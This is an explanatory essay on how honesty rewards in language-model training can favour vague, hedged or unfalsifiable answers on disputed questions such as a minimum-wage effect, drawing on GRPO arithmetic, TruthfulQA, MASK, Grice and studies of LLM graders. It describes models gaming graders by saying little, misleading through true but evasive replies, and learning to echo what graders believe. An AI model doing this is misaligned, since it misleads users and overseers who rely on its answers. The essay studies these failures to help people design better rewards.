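# Vague and unfalsifiable answers as a way to game honesty rewards on disputed questions

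## Honesty rewards and questions that no grader can settle

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually finish training them with rewards: a grader scores the model's answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. An honesty reward is meant to make the model report what it believes. It usually lowers the score for claims that the grader judges false, so the grader, which may be a person, another model or a simple program, has to know or guess which claims are false. This is easy for a claim about the boiling point of water. On a disputed question, where competent judges disagree and no available check settles the answer, the grader has no established answer to compare claims with. A model may then score highest by claiming as little as possible, through caveats, vague wording or statements that nothing could refute, and the honesty reward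 would train it to be evasive.

Suppose a region raised its minimum wage three years ago, and someone asks a model whether the rise reduced employment there. The model might give any of these answers (the figures are invented):

- "Yes. Employment among workers under 25 is about 2 per cent lower than it would have been without the rise."
- "Probably not by much. I'd put the chance that total employment fell by more than 1 per cent at about 25 per cent, because neighbouring regions that left their wage alone followed nearly the same path, though the comparison covers only two years."
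- "The relationship between minimum wages and employment is complex. Some studies point to job losses while others do not, and the effects of any given rise are likely to depend on a range of local factors."

The first is a committed claim, meaning one definite enough that some finding would count against it. The second gives a probability and a reason the reader can inspect. The third is true, but it is hard to imagine any finding about the region that would count against it.

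### How scores become habits

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The policy produces an answer and the grader gives it a numerical score. The algorithm uses only that score, not the grader's reasons for it, to adjust the model's weights so that similar answers become more or less probable. After many thousands of prompts, the model is left with the habits that high-scoring answers had in common.

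One widely used algorithm scores answers against each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* training run), the grader scores them all, and the algorithm computes for each answer $i$ an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

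Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $G$ is the size of the group. Answers that score above the group average become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on how an answer's value compares with that of other answers to the same prompt. In the basic version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so when an answer scores below average, its sound sentences lose probability along with the faulty one.

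Suppose a model gives eight answers to the minimum wage question, seven vague and one committed, and a grader scores each answer 1 for "nothing false here" and 0 otherwise. If the grader rejects the committed answer, its advantage is about −2.6, while each vague answer gets about +0.4. If the grader accepts it, all eight answers score 1 and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) describes the weaker training signal from groups with identical rewards as a known limitation of GRPO. Training on this group can therefore discourage the committed answer but cannot reinforce it. GRPO also penalizes drifting too far from a reference version of the model, which may slow the shift toward vague answers, but that penalty does not depend on how informative an answer is.

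### Honesty and truthfulness

The grader in that example checked for falsehood, which is not quite what an honesty reward is after. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the distinction most later writers use. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true:

$$\text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)) \qquad \text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

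A model that has picked up a wrong employment figure and repeats it in good faith is honest without being truthful. A model that "believes" the wage rise cost jobs, denies it to please the user, and happens to be right is truthful without being honest. (Whether present models have beliefs at all is contested. Researchers who use the word generally mean something like an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it the other way.)

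Both conditions constrain only what a system states, so a system that states nothing meets both, as Evans and colleagues point out. They therefore want developers to also make systems more likely to state a truth when someone asks for it.

Developers who want honesty may reward truth instead, mostly because a grader that reads only the text has no access to the belief behind it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call it a natural proposal to reward true answers and hope that honest ones follow. Evans and colleagues have further reasons for preferring truth as the standard. A developer could escape a belief test by building a system too opaque for anyone to tell what it believes, and a system under pressure to say something false could pass the test by coming to believe the falsehood.

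The hope has some mathematical support. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest when the system considers no other value more probable, and they prove that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. That condition fails on disputed questions, because nobody can reliably work out the answer.

Under another of their theorems, if the grader's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system ends up giving the answers the grader believes. A grader who leans towards "minimum wages do not cost jobs" would then produce a model that gives that answer whatever it had concluded from the evidence. The theorem concerns an ideal system that acts optimally under any change of conditions, so for real models it indicates only the direction in which training pushes them. The formal setting also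 leaves out vagueness, because every question in it picks out one variable and every answer reports a value for that variable. Still, it shows that when the grader cannot verify a claim, training rewards the claim's acceptance rate, the probability that the grader accepts it, which can differ a good deal from the probability that the claim is true.

### What a grader can still check

A grader can still check some claims in an answer to a disputed question. How much a grader can do depends on why people disagree: the evidence may be incomplete, their values may differ, or the question may have more than one meaning. All three reasons apply to some extent in the minimum wage case.

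Nobody observed what employment in the region would have been without the rise, so every estimate rests on some comparison, and economists can reasonably choose different ones. A grader can still check whether a cited study exists and contains the figure attributed to it, or whether the neighbouring regions kept their minimum wage unchanged. Evans and colleagues, who use the minimum wage as an example of reasonable disagreement, add that a model could accurately report surveys of economists. The grader cannot check the conclusion itself. It also cannot mark the "25 per cent" in the second answer from this case alone, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability.

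For conclusions of this kind, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements and accepting any that are sufficiently unconfident. Less confidence, they write in a footnote, "always makes a statement less likely to be judged as a negligent falsehood". A negligent falsehood is a claim that the system should have recognised as too likely to be false. An exact probability can still be penalised, since a grader may find it too high or too low. Under this rule, the third answer about the minimum wage is less likely to be penalised than the second, which seems the wrong way round.

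They see the danger that a model would surround everything it says with caveats. They reply that users would find this irritating and prefer other systems, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. That may well be right about the market, but users' irritation affects the training run only if the developer builds it into the reward.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. Suppose all sides agreed that a minimum wage rise eliminated 400 jobs and raised the pay of 20,000 people. They could still disagree about whether it was a good policy, because people weigh a lost job against a modest raise differently. A grader can check the two numbers, whether the answer attributes positions to people who hold them, and whether its verdict follows from the priorities it declares, but not whether those priorities are correct. A grader that marks down an openly stated verdict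 on this question is enforcing its own priorities rather than rewarding honesty.

Ambiguity is in principle the easiest source of dispute to resolve. "Employment" might mean jobs, hours worked or the share of adults in work, and "reduced" might mean lower than last year or lower than it would otherwise have been, so two economists can give opposite answers and both be correct. If an answer makes its intended meaning clear, the grader can check it against the figures for that meaning, where they exist. The grader can't do this when the meaning is left open, because anyone defending the answer can choose whichever meaning makes it true.

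Even careful question-writers struggle to remove ambiguity. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 factual questions with sourced reference answers, asked two outside researchers to test them, and reworded 43 as a result. They still estimated that readers would dispute 2 to 6 per cent of their evaluations, and doubted that informal questions could get below about 0.5 per cent. Most of their questions were on topics like whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the share of disputed evaluations would probably be higher for questions about labour economics.

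### Saying little on two tests of honesty

TruthfulQA is also the clearest early case of a measure that gives credit for not answering. Its questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. They note that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this standard, so they scored informativeness separately, as the extent to which an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

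The scoring guide needs its second scale, informativeness, because on truth alone, declining to answer scores higher than a correct but hedged answer. Human evaluators gave "I have no comment" a truth score of 1.0, and gave 0.8 to a correct answer that opened with "I'm not sure, but I think". For informativeness, the hedged answer got 0.7, while "no comment" got 0.1 where the question had an answer. "Voodoo dolls have many uses", the guide's example of a vague answer, got 0.2 for informativeness.

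With its ordinary prompt, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, gave true answers to 20.4 per cent of the questions, and answers both true and informative to 18.2 per cent. When Lin and colleagues instructed it to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the share of true answers rose to 58.1 per cent, but the share both true and informative rose only to 21.4 per cent. More than nine-tenths of the apparent gain in truthfulness therefore came from answers that gave the reader little or no information. This experiment changed only the instructions and involved no reward training, but it shows how far a truth score can rise without the model giving readers much more information.

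The smallest version of UnifiedQA, a much smaller question-answering model, matched that truth figure at 58.0 per cent, but only 8.0 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. The match is weaker than it looks because the percentages count any answer scoring at least 0.5 as true. On the unrounded scores, UnifiedQA averages 0.41 and GPT-3 averages 0.59. Lin and colleagues attribute UnifiedQA's poor informativeness to training on tasks with a different format, which is very different from strategic evasion. Of the human participant's answers, 94 per cent were true and 87 per cent were both true and informative.

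The models are long obsolete, but answers are still scored for both truth and informativeness. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores and their product on the same questions. It lists the rate of "I have no comment" separately, noting that this response is only sometimes correct.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty itself. They use one prompt to pressure the model to misstate a fact, for instance while drafting a press statement, and other, neutral prompts to ask about the same fact directly and establish what the model believes. A judge model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a pressured statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. If the pressured reply takes no clear position (their example is "some people say"), they record it as evasion. The headline honesty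 score is one minus the proportion of lies, so an evasive reply counts as much toward the score as a candid one.

This can reverse a ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, was explicitly honest in 47.6 per cent of cases and lied in 26.6 per cent, for a score of 73.4. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was explicitly honest in only 13.9 per cent but scored 86.9 because it lied in 13.1 per cent. The remaining 73 per cent of its cases mix evasion and refusal with cases where it showed no consistent belief to contradict. The last group is probably large, since the model's beliefs were accurate only 23 per cent of the time, so its score doesn't show that it is skilled at evasion. Ren and colleagues publish the honest and lying shares side by side, and their score is a defensible measure of lying alone. It would be a poor training reward, though, because a model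 could maximize it without ever giving a straight answer.

Neither test includes disputed questions like the one about the minimum wage. Every TruthfulQA question has reference answers, and Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded facts that are subjective or widely debated. Both measures therefore gave credit for saying little when the evaluators knew the right answer and could see what the model had left out. A grader has no such reference for the minimum wage question, and would need some reason to think a more definite answer was available before marking down the third answer as evasive.

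## Abstaining, hedging, being vague and being unfalsifiable

The third answer about the minimum wage combines several ways of saying little. It reports that studies are split without applying this to the region, softens its closing claim with "likely to", and appeals to unnamed "local factors". A grader that simply marked down such wording would often be wrong, because answers that are as definite as the evidence allows use the same words. It helps to look first at how each kind of wording affects a claim's content.

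### Counting what a claim rules out

One can think of a claim as dividing the ways the world might be into those that fit the claim and those it rules out. The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) built a measure of content on this idea in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so there are 64 possible results. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman leaves 4 of these results and rules out the other 60, which make up its content.

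To turn content into a number, they weight the possibilities by probability. If $m(c)$ is the probability that a claim $c$ is true before any evidence comes in, then

$$\text{cont}(c) = 1 - m(c) \qquad \text{inf}(c) = -\log_2 m(c)$$

The first measure, cont, is the total probability of everything the claim rules out. The second measures content in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both because no single measure matched all their intuitions about how information adds up. For instance, the bits of two independent claims add, but their cont values do not. On either measure, a less probable claim has more content.

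Suppose that after the wage rise, employment among workers under 25 either fell by up to 4 per cent or rose by up to 1 per cent because of it, and that each of the ten bands of half a percentage point in that range is equally likely.

| Answer | Bands left | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It fell by between 2 and 2.5 per cent" | 1 | 0.9 | 3.32 |
| "It fell by between 1 and 3 per cent" | 4 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
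| "It fell" | 8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| "It fell, rose or stayed the same" | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If a speaker has no evidence beyond those even odds, the chance that each answer is true is one minus its cont, so 10, 40, 80 and 100 per cent. This follows directly from the definition of cont, but it means that scoring that speaker on truth alone would amount to scoring them on lack of content.

High content does not by itself make an answer good. Carnap and Bar-Hillel note that a false sentence can be highly informative in their sense, and that a self-contradiction gets the maximum score because it rules out everything, which makes it "too informative to be true". Content also depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader knows that employment fell, "it fell" adds nothing, while "between 1 and 3 per cent" cuts the remaining bands from eight to four and so adds one bit.

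On a disputed question, people may also disagree about the starting probabilities, and then the exact numbers mean little. Some comparisons hold whatever probabilities people start with. For example, "it fell by between 1 and 3 per cent" implies "it fell", so it has at least as much content.

### Declining, hedging and being coarse

An open abstention, such as "I'd rather not say", rules out none of the ten bands, and the reader can see that. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) also treats claims as sets of possible worlds, and describes abstaining as committing to the set of all of them. "I don't know" is slightly different because it is also a claim about the speaker. If a model had concluded that employment fell, its saying "I don't know" would be false, though few graders could detect this.

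A hedge keeps a definite claim in view and lowers the speaker's commitment to it. "Employment may have fallen by between 2 and 2.5 per cent" mentions one band, but the other nine remain possible, so as a claim about employment it rules out next to nothing. The reader learns only that the speaker gives that band some chance. A number conveys more. Suppose the speaker gives the band a 60 per cent chance and spreads the other 40 evenly over the remaining nine. Relative entropy, a standard way to extend inf to probabilities, measures how far this should move a reader who began with even odds:

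$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 1.08 \text{ bits}$$

That is a little less than the 1.32 bits in "between 1 and 3 per cent". If the speaker had given the band a 10 per cent probability, the answer would have been worth zero bits, because the reader already assumed that. Counting hedging words would miss this difference.

A speaker who makes a coarse claim commits fully, but to something less specific. "It fell by between 1 and 3 per cent" is broad, but a fall of 3.5 per cent would refute it. Jiang and colleagues prefer coarse claims to hedging, arguing that readers can't tell what probability "likely" stands for, and that even "80 per cent" may reflect how sure the model is rather than how often it is right. Their method draws many answers to the same question from a model, groups the ones that mean the same, and starts with the most common answer. It then adds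 the nearest alternatives. If most answers dated Brexit to 2020, for example, it would add 2019 before 2016. A language model then writes a claim that covers the whole set. The method uses a separate batch of questions with known answers to determine how wide the sets must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy.

The resulting claims are easy to check, but a coarse claim leaves out which of its possibilities the speaker finds most probable, while the 60 per cent hedge keeps that information. Jiang and colleagues also deliberately chose an accuracy measure that does not penalise generality, so widening a claim can make it more accurate. They present this as a trade-off for developers to control. A training reward based only on accuracy would lack that control, and disputed questions have no known answers that developers could use to decide how wide claims should be.

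### Blurred edges, double meanings and filler

A claim is vague in the strict sense if it lacks a clear boundary, though people often call coarse claims vague too. "Employment fell slightly" plainly fits a fall of 0.3 per cent and plainly doesn't fit one of 3.8 per cent, but nobody can say where "slightly" stops. If it stops at half a per cent, the claim leaves one band open and has a cont of 0.9, but if it stops at 2 per cent, it leaves four open and has a cont of only 0.6. When the fall turns out to be 1.8 per cent, anyone defending the claim will choose the 2 per cent boundary. Readers can at least see in advance how broad a coarse claim is.

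*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes vague terms, which have one meaning with fuzzy edges, from ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings. "Tall" is vague because no exact height makes someone tall. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and it stays vague even after a speaker chooses one of these, since emotional harm, for example, has no exact threshold either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that models settle on one meaning where several are legitimate, which is nearly the opposite of exploiting the ambiguity. A model can avoid both problems by setting out the meanings and answering for each.

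A speaker can use an ambiguous claim to avoid being proved wrong by switching between its readings, which is equivocation. "The rise cost jobs" might mean that total employment fell, or that at least one employer let someone go because of the rise. A reader will probably take it the first way, and the speaker can fall back on the second if the employment figures contradict the first. A speaker who can choose the reading afterwards has in effect asserted "one or the other". Carnap and Bar-Hillel prove that an either-or claim rules out only what both of its parts rule out. The second reading rules out very little, so the combined claim has little content.

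Long lists of alternatives lose content for the same reason. Carnap and Bar-Hillel calculate that the content of a one-bit claim falls to about 0.41 bits when the speaker adds "or" and a second, independent claim of equal strength. When ten such claims are joined this way, 0.0014 bits remain. An answer that attributes a fall in employment to wages, prices, automation or local demand likewise loses content with each alternative it adds.

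Irrelevant filler can earn credit without being vague. "The region raised its minimum wage three years ago" is true and definite, but the reader already stated it in the question. "Many young people work in hospitality" may be new to the reader without changing the probability of any of the ten bands. A grader that scores factual precision, the share of an answer's claims it marks as supported, gives full credit for both. An answer with one committed claim scores zero if the grader rejects that claim. Adding nine true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 90 per cent. Researchers have found this kind of filler in the answers of some trained models.

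### Claims that nothing could refute

An abstention and an unfalsifiable claim are both compatible with every possible finding, but the unfalsifiable claim sounds as if it rules something out. The philosopher of science Popper (1957), in *Science*, gave the classic account of the difference between claims that evidence could refute and claims that it could not. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight would bend near the sun, so photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it by showing no shift in the stars' positions. Popper thought that no observation could refute Alfred Adler's psychology in this way. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that feelings of inferiority made the first man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and made the second need to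 prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both cases, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Popper concluded that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that the more it forbids, the better. His standard is close to the idea of content as what a claim rules out, but it counts only what someone could observe. A claim can therefore have content and still be hard to falsify. "Somewhere in the region, someone lost a job because of the rise" rules out the possibility that nobody did, but it would be close to impossible to establish that no such person exists.

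Popper describes two ways of escaping refutation, and a model could learn either. Soothsayers predict so vaguely that they can hardly fail. Admirers of a failed theory reinterpret it afterwards, or add an assumption to explain away the bad result. A written answer can include the excuse from the start: "The rise reduced employment, though the losses may not appear in the official figures." The first clause makes a fairly definite claim, but the second gives readers a reason to dismiss the only evidence most of them would check.

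Penalising every claim that fails this test would be a mistake. Popper offered falsifiability as a criterion for whether a theory is scientific, not whether it is true or valuable, and said he had no doubt that Freud and Adler saw certain things correctly. An honest probability, like the 25 per cent in the second answer, also fails the test on a single case. Only checking the calibration of many such estimates could produce evidence against the speaker.

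### Quality without quantity

Content and falsifiability are properties of claims. Evasion is something a speaker does to a listener, and the most useful account of it comes from the philosopher of language Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. He proposed that people in conversation normally cooperate, and that listeners rely on this when they work out what a speaker means. He sorted the expectations involved, which he called maxims, into four groups:

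- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires (and perhaps no more than that).
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

A penalty for false claims enforces only Grice's maxim of Quality. The model can still leave out what the reader asked for, pad the answer with irrelevant truths, or blur its meaning without being penalized. Listeners often rely on the maxims together, though Quality may matter most, and Grice himself considers the view that the others come into play only once a speaker satisfies its first rule. In one of his examples, A is planning a holiday in France with B and would like to visit a friend, C. When A asks where C lives, B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that this is less than A needs. Because A assumes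 that B is cooperating, A concludes that B doesn't know the town and couldn't be more specific without saying something for which B lacked adequate evidence.

A can draw this conclusion only because B would have named the town if he could. A model trained solely against false claims might give the same reply whether or not it knew the town. Readers who took the reply as a sign of ignorance would then come away with a false belief, although every word they read was true. Grice is explicit that what a speaker implies is no part of what the speaker says, so the statement can be true while the implication is false. A grader that checks statements one at a time will not see the implication. (People may extend less of this trust to a chatbot than to a friend, but someone who asks it a question presumably expects it to try to answer.)

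Grice also distinguishes the ways a speaker can fall short of a maxim. B's reply reflects a clash between maxims, since he can't satisfy Quantity without breaching Quality. He could instead opt out openly by saying that his lips are sealed. He could also flout the maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for a hidden message. A tutor does this in another of Grice's examples, by writing a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. Or B could violate the maxim quietly, which is liable to mislead. This quiet violation is evasion, because the speaker withholds something relevant while appearing to answer.

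### Hard cases

Suppose someone asks how many staff a restaurant chain dismissed after a wage rise, and the answer is "around 40". This is vague, because it is unclear whether 48 would count as "around 40". It is also quite informative if the number could have been anything from zero to several hundred, and a count of 150 would refute it. A speaker who knows the exact number is 43 could reasonably give this answer for most purposes. But if the person asking wants to know whether the chain passed a legal threshold of 42, the same speaker would be evading the question by saying "around 40".

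"It depends" has almost no content, since nearly every economic effect depends on something. "It depends on whether employers could raise their prices" has slightly more, because it rules out the possibility that prices made no difference. The answer becomes substantial when the speaker adds the effect in each case, for instance that youth employment fell by less than 1 per cent if employers could raise prices and by 2 to 4 per cent if they could not. Two pricing conditions and ten bands make twenty combinations, and this answer allows six of them. If all twenty are equally likely, its cont is 0.7, higher than that of the statement that employment fell by between 1 and 3 per cent.

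"Some experts believe that the rise reduced employment" is true if two experts believe it, and on a disputed question there are nearly always two who do. A grader can easily confirm the statement, but the reader learns very little from it about employment. The speaker has also attributed the claim to other people, so they take the blame if it proves wrong. The answer would be much more informative if the speaker said how many experts hold the view, who they are and what persuaded them. But if the question was whether any economist still holds the view, "some do" is a complete answer.

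The claim that a minimum wage rise "could contribute to job losses" is weakened twice. "Could" commits the writer only to a possibility, and "contribute to" only to a partial cause of any size. Most readers learn almost nothing from this claim, since few doubted that it was possible. But the same wording can inform a patient who asks whether a new medicine might be causing her headaches, having assumed that it couldn't be. "It could contribute" contradicts her assumption, and it may be the strongest claim her doctor can support.

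A sincere value judgement is the clearest case of a claim that is unfalsifiable but not evasive. "The rise was worth it, because I would accept 400 lost jobs in exchange for higher pay for 20,000 people" is compatible with every finding about employment. But it rules out the opposite verdict and commits the speaker to a way of weighing jobs against pay that a reader can test on other cases. "There are important considerations on both sides" is also unfalsifiable, but it takes no position. A grader that penalised both for being unfalsifiable would be treating a definite position as an evasion.

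A precise answer can also be evasive. A model might answer the minimum wage question by correctly giving the exact date of the rise, the old and new hourly rates and the number of workers covered, but never mention the rise's effect on employment. The model commits to every claim in that answer, but the answer is still evasive if the model had a view about the effect.

Whether an answer is evasive depends on what the speaker could have said, given what it knew and what the reader needed, and not on the wording alone. The third answer about the minimum wage might come from a model that knows the subject only in general terms. It would then be a poor answer, mainly because it doesn't admit how little the model knows, but it wouldn't be evasive. The same text would be evasive if it came from a model that would give the second answer when asked to bet.

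## Why saying little can earn the most reward

The argument that honesty rewards teach models to be evasive depends on three assumptions: graders penalise claims they cannot check, they do not penalise noncommittal wording, and training leads models to the wording that scores best. Each assumption fails for some graders or some training runs. If all three hold, simple arithmetic shows when a vague answer scores highest.

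### When committing pays

Let a committed claim earn 1 point if the grader accepts it and lose $L$ points if the grader rejects it. Call the acceptance rate $q$, and let a noncommittal answer earn $v$. On average, committing earns

$$q \cdot 1 - (1-q) \cdot L = q(1+L) - L$$

and this is more than $v$ only if

$$q > \frac{v+L}{1+L}$$

Suppose that 55 per cent of potential graders lean towards the claim that the wage rise reduced employment and would accept it, so $q = 0.55$, and that a noncommittal answer earns nothing. With $L = 1$, committing earns $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$ on average, slightly more than being vague. With $L = 3$, it earns $0.55 - 3 \times 0.45 = -0.80$, so being vague is much better. The larger penalty raises the acceptance rate at which committing breaks even from 50 to 75 per cent.

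| Penalty for a rejected claim | Needed if vagueness earns −0.5 | Needed if vagueness earns 0 | Needed if vagueness earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 88% |
| 10 | 86% | 91% | 95% |

The score for a noncommittal answer can matter as much as the penalty. If a vague answer gets the full point, as it did from the grader that scored 1 for "nothing false here", the threshold for committing to a claim is 100 per cent whatever the penalty, and no committed claim can score higher than a vague one.

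In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train models with a reward that adds 1 point when the answer is right, deducts $\lambda$ points when it is wrong, and does neither when the model says that it doesn't know. Their break-even confidence, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, equals the threshold above when $v = 0$.

Suppose the model is 90 per cent confident, with good reason, that the rise reduced employment. If graders could see the truth, the acceptance rate would be 0.9, and committing would earn 0.60 even at the higher penalty. But they can't, and 55 per cent of them still accept the claim, so committing still earns −0.80. The formula doesn't include the model's confidence, so 99 per cent confidence would earn the same.

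On checkable questions, by contrast, a model that knows more gives more correct answers, so the grader accepts more of its answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with known solutions. At penalties between 1 and 5, it declined 5 to 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones. It mostly declined where it was likely to be wrong, as an honesty reward should encourage. On a disputed question, learning more about employment in the region may not change the acceptance rate, in which case a more knowledgeable model would have the same incentive to be vague.

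A well-informed model might win graders over by giving good reasons. Its knowledge would then raise the acceptance rate, and vagueness would have less of an advantage. But this requires graders to find sound reasons more convincing than unsound ones, which is hard to count on in a dispute that has already divided competent people.

The model can also choose how specific a claim to make. In the earlier example with ten equally likely bands, a speaker with no evidence faces a grader that always recognises the truth. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, "between 2 and 2.5 per cent" earns −2.6 on average, "between 1 and 3 per cent" earns −1.4 and "it fell" earns 0.2. "It fell, rose or stayed the same" earns the full point from any grader that treats it as a claim. So even among answers that commit to something, the reward favours broader claims unless another part of it rewards precision.

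### Do graders penalise what they cannot check?

A grader can treat the statement that a wage rise caused job losses in at least three ways. If it is told to treat unsupported claims as false, it rejects the statement, committing earns $-L$, and the argument holds. If it scores only the claims it can verify, the statement earns zero. Committing then ties with a vague answer that also earns zero, and a minor feature of the reward, such as a small penalty for length, could decide between them. If it accepts whatever it cannot refute, the statement earns a point and the model has an incentive to make it.

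So the assumption holds for only one kind of grader, and graders often give credit wrongly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared cheap graders with a panel of three frontier models. Each grader decided which items on a checklist were satisfied by answers to medical and science questions. On the medical questions, the weakest grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly gave credit on 37.1 per cent of the items and wrongly withheld it on 1.0 per cent. For GPT-5 the figures were 4.4 and 3.0 per cent. These items mostly concern what an answer contains rather than whether a disputed conclusion is true, but the results give little reason to assume that an uncertain grader will withhold credit.

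Graders that extract claims and check them one by one tend to ignore the rest of the answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a judge prompt that has a model extract an answer's assertions and rate how decisively the answer makes them. If the answer "punts the question", the judge must record an empty assertion and a decisiveness of 1.0, the maximum. The paper uses this score for measurement, where it may be harmless if researchers count non-answers separately. If used as a reward, it would give a non-answer the same score as a plain statement.

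Training can change any quality of an answer that the reward doesn't measure. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model rewarded for the share of its claims that a checker supported. After training, the model won only 43.5 per cent of comparisons with the model it started from, partly because some of its facts were less relevant to the question.

A developer can choose how much reward a model gets for saying little. The grading instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) label refusals separately but mark "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless both candidates are right, so a model gains nothing by hedging between two answers. This rule works because each question has one known answer. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, uses a judge that sometimes finds nothing to compare between a caption and a reference caption. Full marks in those cases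 would make short or noncommittal captions look artificially good, so the designers lowered $v$ by giving such captions a neutral score.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a simpler remedy, training only on checkable questions where the grader is always right, can fail to produce honest answers on disputed ones. This result complements their earlier one, that a system trained by a grader with learnable mistakes ends up giving the answers the grader believes.

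Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels. If every label is right, a system that reports whether the code works earns exactly the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only after training, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the system that predicts the engineer's answer an evaluation simulator. They show that if the grader would err anywhere outside the training questions, a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce the simulator instead of the honest system.

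The theorem gives no probability, and real training methods could favour one system over the other for reasons it leaves out. But it does show that honesty on easy questions doesn't guarantee honesty on hard ones.

The argument for vagueness is weaker when graders mostly agree, because a model that can predict their opinion can earn more by stating it than by hedging. Suppose the model is 90 per cent confident that the rise cost jobs, but 80 per cent of graders believe that it didn't. With a penalty of 3, the honest claim earns −2.2 on average, a vague answer earns 0, and the claim that the rise cost no jobs earns 0.2. Vagueness earns the most when graders are divided, or when they reject every claim of this kind.

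### How judges score hedged and vague wording

Vague answers can earn the most reward only if graders also don't penalize noncommittal wording. Developers now use language models for much of their grading, and most studies of these graders find that open hedging lowers an answer's score.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether hedging affects how LLM judges mark answers. It adds common hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions, then has a judge mark the plain and hedged versions against a reference answer. The hedges don't change whether an answer is correct, but GPT-4o accepted 92.7 per cent of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 73.7 per cent when they were hedged. If each accepted answer earned 1 point and each rejected answer lost 1, hedging would cut the average reward for these correct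 answers from 0.85 to 0.47.

Hedging did not make wrong answers more likely to be accepted either. GPT-4o accepted 17.9 per cent of the wrong answers in the same collection when they were plain and 11.4 per cent when they were hedged. The effect of hedging varied widely between judges. The small Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0 per cent of the correct answers when they were plain and 47.8 per cent when they were hedged, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more with the hedge (88.5 per cent) than without it (86.5 per cent).

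Those judges are old, but newer models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the field. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to give numerical scores, which developers can use in training. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, whereas an honesty reward should do the opposite.

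The evidence about human graders is mixed. Hedges barely affected the nine people who marked EMBER answers, whose accuracy was 87.3 per cent on plain answers and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones. Yet *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against hedges in the choices people made in preference datasets, which are used to train reward models. The reward model it tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrasing 0.82 and hedged phrasing −1.86. The human results probably differ because EMBER's annotators marked correctness against a reference answer, while people giving preferences simply chose the answer they thought better. Grading an answer to a disputed question is more like giving a preference.

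The way models write is consistent with this. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained on human preferences used more confident phrases than hedges, while versions without that training used more hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises other studies that found little hedging, including one in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, but does not directly test, that penalising long answers reduces hedging further because hedges are among the first words models cut.

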